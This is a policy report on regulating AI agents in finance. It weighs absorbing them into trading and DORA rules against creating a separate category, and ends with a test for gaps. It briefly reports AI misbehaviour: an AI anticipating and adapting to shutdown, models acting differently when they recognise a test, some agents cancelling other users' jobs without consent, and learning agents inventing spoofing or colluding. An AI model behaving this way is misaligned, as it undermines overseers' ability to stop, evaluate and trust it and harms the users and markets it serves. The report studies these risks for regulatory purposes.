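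Adrian presented this as a possible bad outcome, not a forecast. It is consistent with the October 2014 swing in US government bond prices, which occurred on trading platforms without circuit breakers. Loans and stakes in private companies may have no trading platform on which to install circuit breakers. Regulating AI agents under existing trading rules is therefore safer for listed shares than for private credit.

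### Switching off a system that a firm depends on

A firm that suspends a trading program usually loses some business, but suspending an agent could stop the firm from working. Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability*, a set of slides for a banking supervision conference, that nobody can simply turn off AI systems once other systems depend on them. A shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault that prompted it, particularly if AI systems at several institutions interact. Danielsson adds that an AI system may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them.

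Members of an expert group convened by the Bank of England raised a similar problem. Their example, recorded in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), was a kill switch that stops a faulty system but also impedes payments across the financial system.

Danielsson's point about dependence is persuasive, but the slides don't show how dependent financial firms already are. A firm can also reduce the problem in advance. For example, an insurer could withdraw its agent's permission to pay claims while still letting it read and sort them. RTS 6 similarly requires a kill switch that can cancel some orders and leave others. DORA already requires plans for keeping important services running when a system fails.

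A plan to fall back on manual processing works only if the firm can still do the work manually. An insurer that has dismissed most of its claims staff cannot quickly return to processing claims by hand. A supervisor could ask the firm to run without the agent for a day, and would learn more from that than from a written plan. Absorbing AI agents into existing regulatory categories is riskier if supervisors copy the kill switch from trading rules without checking what happens after a firm uses it.

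### Agents that work in groups

Firms increasingly divide a task among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone also behaves safely in a team. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

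The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even a program that treated exactly 27 of the 28 and discharged everyone else would have cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and over roughly 30 runs each, teams tended to choose less safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about 1 point. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A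 firm therefore can't predict a team's behaviour by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent left the overall result to others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice harm, or to try to fix it. Together these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker on the news task. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any part of it.

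The experiments covered software and consulting tasks but no financial ones. Still, Citigroup's separate tests of each system had a similar weakness, and the lesson that firms should test the whole chain applies in both settings.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently in use, which weakens any testing before deployment. Tests that replay past events have a related problem, because a model may recognise the event. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false 2013 news report about President Obama that had briefly moved the stock market. Gemini sold in 28% of cases and often named the original hoax in its replies. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases.

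The agents in a group may also work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. They compared one agent serving all the users with separate agents for each user.

In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had more work than the budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

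Agents sometimes did better with less communication. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents successfully booked 81% of urgent patients without a direct message channel and about 70% with one, perhaps because agents without the channel could still read shared notes.

The best remedies depended on the setting. When agents placed group orders, many submitted the order before reading a message about what one user needed. The researchers reran failed orders with a platform check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46% for reruns without the check. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout helped little.

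That check works much like a pre-trade control at an exchange, and it was possible because all the agents used one platform. The forty treasury agents that withdraw their deposits from a bank share no platform except the bank itself and the payment system. None of the experiments here involved a bank run, so it is uncertain whether agents would coordinate as badly with real deposits at stake.

### Which lessons transfer

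The lessons from failures inside one firm transfer best to AI agents. A firm should be responsible for its agent, enforce limits outside the model, check totals as well as single actions, and test the whole chain. These measures don't require an exchange, and supervisors can ask for them under existing categories.

The lessons about containing harm between firms apply less well to AI agents. Containment worked in share trading because regulators could change the rules of a few venues and reach everyone who traded there. Payment networks offer a similar point of control, but most of the other tools agents use do not.

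| How agents differ from trading programs | Effect on absorption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many actions can wait | Safer | Firms can delay and check payments in ways that a market maker can't |
| Many firms may use the same model | Riskier | Each firm can comply while all of them make the same mistake |
| Agents use many tools and ordinary language | Riskier, except for payments | Many actions never pass through a gateway with numerical limits |
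| Often no venue can pause, price or cancel their actions | Riskier | Losses are harder to see and to reverse |
| Firms may depend on them for essential work | Riskier without a tested alternative | Using the kill switch could stop the service |
| They may work in teams or meet other users' agents | Riskier | Tests of one agent don't predict what the group will do |

How well the comparison holds depends more on what a firm lets its agent do than on which model the agent uses. If an agent can only pay known suppliers, with a daily cap and an overnight delay, the lessons from trading algorithms cover most of the danger. If the same model could negotiate contracts, alter records and move the firm's deposits, several of the riskier differences would apply at once.

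## The arguments for and against a separate category

If the danger depends mainly on what a firm lets its agent do, a law about AI agents as such could regulate the wrong thing. Lawyers have argued about laws of this kind since the early years of the internet. Supporters and opponents of a separate category also disagree about whether a definition of "AI agent" could last, whether existing law already makes somebody responsible, what supervisors would learn, and whether to act before anything goes badly wrong.

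### Should the law name a technology?

Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, made the best-known case against a separate category at a conference on internet law. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) recalls a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that it offered no course in "the law of the horse". Many court cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, racing, veterinary care and injuries from kicks. But Easterbrook argued that a student who read only those cases would learn contract and negligence law badly, and would be less useful even to a horse dealer than one who had studied the general rules.

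Easterbrook's other reason was that he thought lawyers' predictions about new technology were very likely to be false. He expected his own knowledge of the internet to be out of date in five years, if not five months. Judges still disagreed about how the law applied to photocopiers, even though everybody understood the technology.

The invoice agent shows the appeal of this view. A payment limit that applied to the whole invoice, rather than to each payment, would prevent the agent, a script or a dishonest clerk from paying €27,000 in three parts, while a rule about AI agents would stop only the agent.

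In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that rules often depend on facts they don't mention. Laws against selling pornography to children worked in shops partly because shopkeepers could see that a customer was a child. Website owners couldn't, so similar rules were much harder to apply online. Lessig described four constraints on people: law, social norms, prices, and architecture, by which he meant the physical world or, online, the software. A change in architecture can make a law ineffective even if the law stays the same.

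Financial rules also depend on human traits that they don't mention. Fear of losing their job may deter a clerk from splitting an invoice, but an agent has no job to lose. Human treasurers take time to hear a rumour about a bank, doubt it and call a colleague. No rule requires this delay, but it gives the bank a few hours to respond.

Lessig's reply is a good reason to study a technology closely, but it doesn't by itself justify a separate category, because lawmakers can also change the architecture so that the old rule works again. For pornography, Lessig preferred a digital ID that marked a user as a child to one that adults had to show. The equivalent for agents might be a label showing a bank that a payment instruction came from an agent, and on whose behalf. Hong Kong's Project SAGE is studying something similar. Lessig also warned that the more an ID certifies, the more regulation it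 makes possible, so a label with a customer's full identity could serve purposes unrelated to payments.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, takes a position between the two. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, pointed out that most new technology creates no need for the law to catch up, because all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. But technological change does sometimes cause legal problems, and *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), also by Bennett Moses, sorts them into four types. They fit AI agents quite well:

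| Legal problem | Example with AI agents | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| No rule deals with the new conduct | Forty agents withdraw deposits from one bank at once | A new duty, perhaps for somebody other than the forty firms |
| Nobody is sure how an old rule applies | Wrong insurance payments may or may not be an ICT-related incident | A ruling or guidance from the EU authorities |
| An old rule covers too much or too little | The US spoofing ban requires intent, but a program learned to spoof by itself | New wording in the ban |
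| An old rule has lost its point | A person must approve each of 20,000 actions a day | Checks on totals and samples |

Only the case of the forty agents comes close to justifying a separate category. The other problems need fixes to particular rules, which a new category might leave unchanged.

Bennett Moses later discussed the problems with making technology itself the target of regulation, in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013). The trading record illustrates one problem with targeting technology, since the same harm can have very different causes. Knight's router ran ordinary code and Citigroup's bad orders began with a typing mistake, so a law about advanced trading technology could have missed both.

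*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators generally choose their targets by function and consequences, and use technical properties only in narrow circumstances. This is easiest when a company builds a system for one task, such as scoring loans, because lending rules then apply to it. But an agent may have no single task, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's risks often appear when somebody gives it new tools or puts it to a new use that may have little to do with its original purpose.

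Although its argument sounds like one for regulating agents as a separate category, *Regulating AI Agents* recommends looking at the tools, permissions and surroundings that shape what an agent does, and at the contract, tort and financial law that already governs them. People who worry about agents can therefore agree with much of what Easterbrook said.

Easterbrook's argument is weakest on harm between firms. He accepted that lawmakers would make mistakes about the internet, but thought people could bargain around them. If the law gave a right to the wrong person, somebody could buy it, so he wanted the first allocation of rights to be easy to reverse. An investor can't bargain in advance with every firm whose program might sell during a crash, so a mistake in the rules remains until a regulator corrects it.

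### Could a definition of "AI agent" last?

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body whose members trade in wholesale markets or use them. In *AI in Trading* (2026), the FMSB warned that any definition of AI in these markets risks going out of date. A definition broad enough to last may cover statistical methods that firms have used for decades. The FMSB preferred a spectrum, with simple regression at one end and generative AI at the other. In the middle are some kinds of machine learning that not everybody considers AI.

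Even Knight's router counts as AI under some definitions but not others. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, describes three generations of AI in trading, the first of which consists of programs that follow if-then rules, including programs that route orders. The router would not be AI under the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems that only follow rules people have defined.

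Some lawyers are more optimistic. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls the AI Act's definition "future-proof" and surprisingly technology neutral. The definition covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. But the European Commission had to publish guidelines on what it covers. According to the guidelines, firms' long use of a system can indicate that it does only basic data processing and falls outside the definition. This may be a sensible way to exclude old statistical methods, but a system's age is a poor indicator of how much damage it can do.

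The EU's definition of algorithmic trading is better evidence that a definition can last. Lawmakers adopted it in 2014, long before anyone used a language model to trade, and ESMA applied it to AI in 2026 without new wording because it depends on what a program decides about an order. Firms also can't easily avoid it, since an order completed by a program still falls under the definition when a trader approves it. But the definition is broad. Nearly all professional trading now involves algorithms, so the category no longer separates unusual firms from ordinary ones.

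The definition is also precise because it applies to orders. An order has a price, a size and a time, and a lawyer can ask whether a program chose any of them. Outside markets, lawmakers could similarly regulate any program that decides, with limited human intervention, whether, when or whom a firm pays. This would cover the claims agent and the invoice agent, but also a 20-year-old program that pays small claims by fixed rules. Covering the old program may be acceptable, since even a simple program can be dangerous if it can release payments. But the definition would miss the purchasing agent that accepts a supplier's new terms by e-mail. If lawmakers added programs that make commitments, change records or disclose data, the definition would cover most business software.

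The failure of Regulation AT suggests that a definition broad enough to be hard to avoid will survive politically only if it places few duties on most of the firms it covers. The proposal combined a broad definition with heavy duties, and opponents still objected after the CFTC narrowed it to about 120 firms, although much of their anger was about source code. Its failure doesn't prove that lawmakers can't define automated trading.

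A firm could avoid a threshold by splitting its activity among several agents. If registration applied to any agent that pays out more than €1 million a day, the firm could run three agents that pay out €400,000 each. To prevent this, the rule would have to add their payments together. *Regulating AI Agents* raises a related objection to recent laws that cover only large developers, because smaller companies can also build or deploy highly capable agents.

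Firms may also change their technology to escape a rule. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the example of the EU's law on genetically modified organisms, which regulates organisms partly by the technique used to make them. The law exempts some older methods, such as causing mutations with radiation, even if the resulting plant has the same trait as a regulated one. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls products that comply with a rule's text but evade its purpose "perverse innovations".

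A firm could cheaply avoid a law on AI agents by adding a person to approve what they do. Under many definitions, including the one the FSB drafted, an agent acts independently. If a firm's duties applied only when nobody approved each action, it could pay somebody to click "approve" 2,000 times in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, that person would have only 14.4 seconds for each decision. ESMA's approach would prevent this because it is based on what the program decided before the person clicked.

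A lasting definition is possible, but it would probably describe decisions that firms delegate to software and leave out the word "AI". That category would include many old programs, and it might not be what supporters of a category for AI agents wanted.

### Is somebody already responsible?

Defenders of existing rules say that the regulated firm and its managers already answer for what an agent does. *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance* (Bonabi, 2026) applies this to brokers that offer AI agents to ordinary investors, such as Robinhood, which has launched "Agentic Accounts", and ThinkMarkets, which lets traders place orders in everyday language. Bonabi, a lawyer, argues that investors have long connected their own programs to brokers. They now write their instructions in English instead of code, but the client still chooses the strategy and the broker still provides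 market access.

Before approving such a product, Bonabi would want records of the client's instruction, the AI's interpretation of it and the resulting order. He would also ask how the firm manages updates that make the same instruction produce different results. Bonabi founded a company that sells compliance software, so he has a commercial interest in firms asking these questions. They are still good questions, and brokers have a reason to ask them because they already have a duty to supervise their business.

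The argument depends on the client still making the investment decision. Suppose a client writes, "Keep my savings safe if the market looks bad." The agent decides that the market looks bad and sells everything, and prices recover within minutes. The broker's records could show exactly what happened without settling who decided to sell. Bonabi accepts that the legal analysis gets more complex as a product moves from carrying out instructions towards giving advice.

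The FMSB wants every AI agent that trades to have two human owners, one for its code and one for how the business uses it. It gives the example of a firm whose AI reads notes of calls and e-mails with a client, then recommends charging that client more. If the client complains, the firm may be unable to say why the price changed. The FMSB says responsibility for errors can't lie solely with a model, but the client would probably want to know the reason for the increase as well as who is responsible.

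According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the apparent consensus is that an AI agent can't be an agent under the common law, which does not let a computer program act for somebody as an employee or representative does. A court would therefore have to look for a person or company behind the AI agent to hold responsible. Defenders of the existing categories can add that unforeseen acts by AI agents are not so new a problem, since employers have long had to pay for many wrongs that employees commit at work, including wrongs the employer neither foresaw nor reviewed.

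This is a convincing answer about who pays, but a less convincing one about who is to blame. If a manager took every reasonable step, a supervisor must either penalise somebody who isn't at fault or penalise nobody. Critics fear this will happen often with very autonomous agents, because the manager named on the document would have little control over what the agent does.

The FMSB comes close to conceding this in a case study where two dealers each use an agent that sets corporate bond prices and keeps learning from its own trades. The FMSB accepts that an agent might mistake the effect of its own trading for news about the market and trade even more. An agent might also learn that placing and quickly cancelling large orders gets better results, which could amount to spoofing. The FMSB says this much autonomy would make it harder to decide how to test a system and whether its controls are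 "reasonably designed", which is the standard the Market Access Rule depends on. If nobody knows what controls are reasonable for an agent that keeps learning, a manager can't be sure of having complied, and an examiner will find it hard to prove a violation.

A separate category would not help anyone foresee what an agent will do, but lawmakers could use it to replace a vague standard with specific steps, such as a test on unusual cases and a daily cap. A manager who skipped a step would be at fault whatever the agent did. However, lawmakers can write the same steps into an existing category, as the EU did for trading algorithms in RTS 6.

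Consumers' own agents are a harder case, because the firm that pays may not be the one that made the mistake. In a June 2026 speech, Breeden gave the example of asking an agent to "refill my fridge". Suppose the agent spends £400, mostly on wine, for a customer who doesn't drink. The customer authorised the agent, the shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the bank checked the right credentials. Breeden named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards, but did not say who should bear the loss. The UK Treasury was planning to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

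*Governing AI Agents* mentions the possibility of treating agency as a spectrum and applying more of the law on human agents as an AI agent's autonomy increases. A court might then ask how much authority the customer had given, as it would if a housekeeper had bought the wine. This suits the problem better than an all-or-nothing category, though banks and shops would be unsure of the answer until courts had decided some cases.

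None of this resolves the case of the forty treasury agents, where each firm is responsible only for its own withdrawal and nobody is responsible for the resulting run on the bank. Defenders of existing rules have no good answer to this problem, but a separate category wouldn't solve it either if its duties fell only on individual firms.

### What supervisors could see and learn

Azzutti thinks supervisors know too little about trading algorithms, even in the EU. Firms largely assess their own compliance, and supervisors have no significant role in testing. Firms have no standard format for describing how they built and trained a system. Supervisors can ask for details, but it is unclear what the law entitles them to know about a system that learns. Trading venues do much of the surveillance, and each monitors only its own platform.

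A separate category could come with a register of agents and a duty to report when they cause harm. The strongest reason for collecting such reports is that serious failures may be too rare for one firm to learn from. Suppose 50 banks use similar agents, and each bank has a 2% chance per year of a particular failure. The chance that one bank sees it at least once in five years is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

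Most banks would conclude that their agents were safe. The expected number of failures at all 50 banks over the same period is:

50 × 0.02 × 5 = 5

A supervisor who received all five reports could warn the other banks. (These numbers are invented, and similar agents might all fail on the same day, which would teach the lesson at a higher price.)

A register could also show which firms depend on the same model. Breeden suggested that central banks might use AI to build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation that would show how participants affect each other. The simulation's results would depend on what the central bank knew about real agents, including their instructions and how much money they can move.

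Opponents reply that firms already report too much. A bank may already have to report a data leak by its agent twice, and a separate category might add a third report. Supervisors could avoid some of this duplication by adding a question to existing forms, such as whether an AI agent took the action that caused the incident. This would cost little and let supervisors count the incidents that agents cause. However, it would only cover events that firms already have to report, so it might miss the insurer that wrongly pays 100 claims a day.

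The quality of a register depends on how firms label what they register, as ESMA found with trading strategies. If registering an agent brought extra inspections, some firms would probably rename their agents "workflow automation", or divide one agent into several tools that each seem harmless. A firm that wanted to look modern might instead register software that barely qualifies. A register based on permissions would be harder to manipulate, because whether a program has access to the payment system doesn't depend on what the firm calls it.

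Firms will also resist a register that requires too much information. The CFTC's demand for source code helped defeat Regulation AT, although a supervisor could have learned a good deal from trading limits and test results alone.

Coglianese, who studies regulation, argues that the problems caused by new technologies resemble ones that regulators have long handled. He thinks regulators need better technology, but most of all skilled people who understand these problems and their causes. A regulator can hire such people without a new category. A category might help it get the budget for them, and specialists who see agents from many firms would learn faster than examiners who each see one or two. But a specialist team could lead bank examiners to think that agents weren't their responsibility, much as Knight left a market emergency mainly to its technology staff.

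The case for better information is stronger than the case for a separate category. Supervisors could get much of what they need from a list of agents with access to money or important records and a question added to existing forms. They would still need a new trigger for losses that happen while every system is working.

### Before a disaster or after one

The first argument for waiting is that people know little about a new technology. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that regulators should wait while a technology is still taking shape, and that the less formed it is, the harder it is to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that early laws have hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. It concludes that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it".

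On the other side, Azzutti, in *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, complains that financial regulation too often reacts only when a crisis forces it to. In his timeline, machine learning in trading starts in about 2000 and deep learning in about 2010, while the last major EU reform dates from 2012–14. The dates for the technology come from published research, so firms may have adopted it later. The timeline also doesn't show that the law's delay did any damage.

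The record from trading is mixed. The Market Access Rule was in force before Knight's failure and didn't prevent it, while US exchanges adopted a common pause for individual shares only after the flash crash. Waiting cost some investors money, but regulators learned what to build, and most prices soon recovered. Waiting is much less attractive if the first disaster is a bank run or the leak of thousands of medical records, which nobody can reverse.

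The speed of AI makes the choice harder. Breeden noted that the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019, and about every four months in 2024. The EU adopted MiFID II in May 2014 and began applying it in January 2018, about 44 months later. Over 44 months, doubling every four months gives:

2^(44 ÷ 4) = 2¹¹ ≈ 2,000 times

Both sides can cite this figure, though it shouldn't be read as a forecast and the length of a software task doesn't measure financial risk. A detailed law could describe systems that no longer exist by the time it applies, while a regulator who waits for a disaster before drafting rules may leave the next few generations of systems without suitable ones.

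### The FMSB and Breeden

The FMSB's paper of February 2026 is the fullest defence of existing trading rules. It finds that many risks are already well managed and that there is "at present" no clear need for a separate framework for AI. Its main evidence is that firms most often use AI to supply one input to a larger system. For example, AI may forecast how many shares will trade in the next hour, while ordinary code divides the client's order and sends it. Limits on price, size and position apply outside the AI and restrict the harm a bad forecast can do.

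The FMSB also argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, not from the technique. It doubts that firms will always be able to explain how advanced models reach their results, and recommends monitoring the outputs instead. A firm may not know why a model predicted a price, but it can check later whether the prediction was right. Monitoring outputs is more practical than ESMA's expectation that trading algorithms should be explainable, but it helps less with a rare failure that has not yet appeared in any output.

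The paper draws on discussions with the FMSB's members, who would have to pay for new rules but also know how trading systems work. It acknowledges that its conclusions would change if an AI system operated without human supervision, or if firms put AI inside the controls themselves. In February the FMSB knew of no direct use of generative AI in wholesale trading. By July, Bonabi was describing AI products that place orders for ordinary investors, a market the FMSB had not examined.

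Some of the FMSB's reassurances don't extend to agents. It relied partly on US guidance about model risk, which it said applied equally to AI. Two months later, new guidance from the US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI. The FMSB also says model risk management uses validation and testing to deal with the danger of many systems acting alike, but a firm's validators can't test its competitors' systems. It says collusion between AI agents is in principle no different from collusion between human traders, but the programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated learned to collude without communicating.

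Breeden accepted much of this account of current practice in a speech at a European Central Bank conference on June 30, 2026. She cited the FMSB's paper as evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but added that this "could change quickly". She therefore disagrees with the FMSB less about today's controls than about how long they will be enough.

Breeden's proposals for trading are mostly experiments and questions. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features make agents follow each other. Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

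A guardrail that halts trading doesn't necessarily need a legal category for AI. A circuit breaker that stops everyone's trading works without exchanges knowing who sent each order. Stopping only AI agents would require a label on every order and a definition of what the label means. Breeden spoke of stopping trading across the whole market, which suggests a circuit breaker, but she did not say what would trigger it or how an exchange would distinguish trading caused by a faulty model from trading caused by bad news.

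Her most concrete ideas are about recovering from cyber-attacks. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022, and whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems. These measures would also help after a failure by the firm's own agent, and nobody would need to classify the agent first.

Breeden argued that regulators should keep asking whether technology-neutral frameworks are sufficient, and that countries shouldn't wait for a crisis before learning to cooperate. She did not call for a separate category, and she left open what a more sophisticated framework would contain and who would have duties under it.

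### Azzutti's grades of risk

Azzutti thinks technology-neutral rules leave supervisors "short-sighted" about what newer kinds of AI can do, because the rules treat every trading algorithm alike. He looks for a better approach by comparing the EU's trading rules with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply to trading.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | MiFID II and RTS 6, trading algorithms |
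|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, including misuse, throughout the system's life | Controls before, during and after trading |
| Data | Training and test data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Little about how firms choose or prepare data |
| Documents | A detailed file on purpose, design, components and monitoring | Details of strategies, limits and tests if the supervisor asks |
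| Transparency | The provider must help users interpret the system's results | Compliance staff need a general understanding of the algorithms |
| Human oversight | People must be able to interpret results, resist relying on them too much, and stop the system | Live monitoring, automatic alerts and a kill switch |

Azzutti finds the AI Act generally more detailed than the EU's trading rules, though the two are fairly close on risk management. The trading rules are stricter in places. RTS 6 requires firms to keep testing separate from live trading, while the AI Act allows some tests in real conditions. The AI Act also allows some risk to remain after a provider has worked to reduce it, but EU law prohibits all market manipulation and punishes even attempts.

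The comparison between the AI Act and the trading rules has two weaknesses as an argument for change. First, the Act's longer list of duties falls mainly on companies that provide AI systems, while the trading rules apply to firms that use them, so one would expect the Act to say more about design. Second, the Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows whether the extra detail prevents failures or mainly produces documents.

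Azzutti opposes treating all AI in trading as high-risk because some systems are much more dangerous than others, heavy duties for all would discourage smaller competitors, and supervisors would spend their limited resources on harmless systems. Instead, he suggests grading each system on three dimensions. "Methods" is the type of AI, including how autonomous and how opaque it is. "Capability" is what the system can do, so one that only analyses data would score lower than one that also trades. "Materiality" is how badly it could harm the market, given its strategy, its access and the firm's controls. Systems with high grades would face duties modelled on the AI Act.

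He calls the scheme preliminary and gives no scores, but some invented ones show how much depends on the details. Suppose a supervisor scores each dimension from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores:

| System | Methods | Capability | Materiality | Grade | Grade without methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning tool that only writes research | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Knight's router | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
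| Agent that learns while trading corporate bonds | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 6 |

Scored on all three dimensions, the bond agent looks twice as dangerous as the router that nearly destroyed Knight. Without the methods score, the router ranks as more dangerous. The FMSB would presumably drop that score, since it thinks risk comes from the task. Keeping it could also tempt firms to choose an older technique just to get a lower grade. But a system that learns might invent a form of spoofing that its programmers never considered, which a conventional program can't do, so supervisors may want more evidence about a learning system before it trades.

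Azzutti strongly criticises technology neutrality, but his proposal is closer to adding duties than to creating a separate category. Trading firms would keep their licences and supervisors, and the riskiest systems would face extra requirements within the rules for algorithmic trading. A similar scheme could cover agents that pay claims or manage a firm's cash, if supervisors could agree on the risk scores.

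Grades would be least reliable for interaction failures. An agent that manages one insurer's €50 million deposit might deserve a low score for materiality, because one withdrawal of that size should not make a sizeable bank fail. But forty such agents built on the same model can together withdraw €2 billion. Azzutti includes financial stability in his materiality score, but a firm grading its agent would know only about that agent. The supervisor would therefore have to set that part of the grade and revise it whenever another firm bought the same model.

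## A test for choosing between absorption, added duties and a separate category

A supervisor could use grades like Azzutti's to rank AI systems by danger, but a high grade doesn't mean there is a gap in the law. Knight's router was very dangerous, but the Market Access Rule already covered it. The test below is meant to identify gaps. It is this report's synthesis of the evidence from trading and DORA, and no supervisor has adopted it.

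| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does an existing rule bind someone able to control the agent? | Widen an existing licence, put the duty on a gatekeeper or, if neither works, create a separate category |
| Does the rule's trigger apply when the agent does harm although every system works? | Add a trigger, such as an error rate or a loss above a set amount |
| Is there a control point before the agent's actions take effect? | Require one, such as a daily cap or an overnight delay, or take away the permission |
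| Does the harm stay within one firm? | Use market-wide measures |
| Would the supervisor see the harm in what firms report? | Add it to the reports |

If every answer is yes, absorption is enough.

### Why the remedies differ

A missing trigger, control point or report is a gap in a duty that somebody already has. Lawmakers can fill it by adding to that duty, as the EU did when it required trading firms to have pre-trade controls and a kill switch. The firms kept their licences and supervisors. A separate category would need the same new requirements, and lawmakers would also have to define "AI agent".

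Stricter duties for each firm wouldn't stop forty treasury agents from withdrawing deposits from one bank. Harm that arises across firms therefore needs a measure that applies to the whole market, as US price bands do. It often doesn't need to mention AI.

The case for a separate category is strongest when existing law gives no one a duty that could be extended. Even then, lawmakers should first try two simpler remedies. They can widen an existing licence, as Germany did in 2013 for high-frequency traders that used only their own money, or put the duty on a regulated firm that the agent must go through, as the SEC did with brokers. A separate category makes sense if no existing licence could sensibly cover the company that controls the agent, and the agent can do harm without going through a regulated firm.

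One agent can cause several kinds of harm, and a supervisor should ask the questions about each of them. The answers can also change while the model stays the same. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five roles that a person can have alongside AI, from "operator", who uses AI as a tool, to "observer", who watches results while the AI acts within agreed limits. The fourth role is "approver", who signs off key steps. A firm can turn its approvers into observers by changing one setting, which leaves no control point if their approval was the only one.

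### What the test would have meant in 2009

Suppose an SEC official had asked these questions about US share trading in 2009, before the flash crash and the Market Access Rule.

The official would have found a duty holder, because brokers were legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers. But no SEC rule specifically required brokers to check every order automatically before it reached an exchange, and with naked access nobody made those checks. The remedy would have been to add that duty for brokers, as the SEC proposed in January 2010.

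By then, the fund losses of August 2007 had made harm across firms a known problem, and such harm calls for market-wide measures. But the US already had circuit breakers for the whole share market, and a sensible official might have thought them sufficient. The test does not show that individual shares also needed a common pause.

The official would also have noticed that no single record covered orders across all US share markets, and would have asked for one.

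The advice would therefore have been to add duties for brokers, improve the records and consider more protection for the whole market, but not to create a separate category for algorithms. US regulators did roughly this over the next few years, though much of it came after the crash.

Futures markets are a harder case because many fast traders there were unregistered, but their brokers and exchanges could block their orders. If blocking orders counts as controlling a program, the brokers and exchanges were already duty holders, and the registration requirement proposed in Regulation AT was unnecessary. A supporter of the proposal would reply that a broker can stop an order but can't test the algorithm behind it.

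This is a weak check on the test because the questions come from the same record and should fit it. The official would probably also have missed programs that learn to collude.

### The answers for five agents

| Agent | Duty holder? | Trigger? | Control point? | Harm within one firm? | Visible in reports? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's coding agent | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Absorption |
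| An insurer's claims agent | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if payments wait | Yes | Probably not | Added duties |
| A trading firm's agent | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly | Existing trading rules and market-wide measures |
| A retail customer's agent at a broker | Unclear | Partly | Yes, for orders | No | Partly | Added duties for brokers and market-wide measures |
| A technology company's shopping and payment agent | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for payments | For now | No | Added duties and perhaps wider licensing; the best candidate for a separate category |

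### The coding agent and the claims agent

Software engineering is one of the most established uses of AI in finance, according to Mills. Suppose a bank's agent fixes bugs and writes updates, and engineers approve each release. The bank is responsible for its software, and new code has no effect until the bank releases it, which makes the release a natural control point. If bad code causes an outage or a data leak, the usual ICT duties apply.

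The bank may not understand the model, but it controls what surrounds the model. In September 2026 the FCA published observations on this "harness" (the environment, controls and processes around a model) but introduced no new rules (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

Code can also do harm while it runs perfectly. Suppose the agent changes how the bank rounds interest, and 300,000 savers each lose 40 pence a month:

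300,000 × £0.40 × 12 = £1.44 million a year

This may not be an ICT incident, but the UK's Consumer Duty would cover it. Absorption still works as long as the bank doesn't leave the agent entirely to its ICT team or let the agent approve its own releases.

The insurer's claims agent has a clear duty holder, and the insurer can create a control point by holding payments until the evening. The trigger is the problem. UK conduct rules apply when the agent wrongly refuses claims, but DORA's trigger may not be met when it wrongly pays them, even though the losses could be large.

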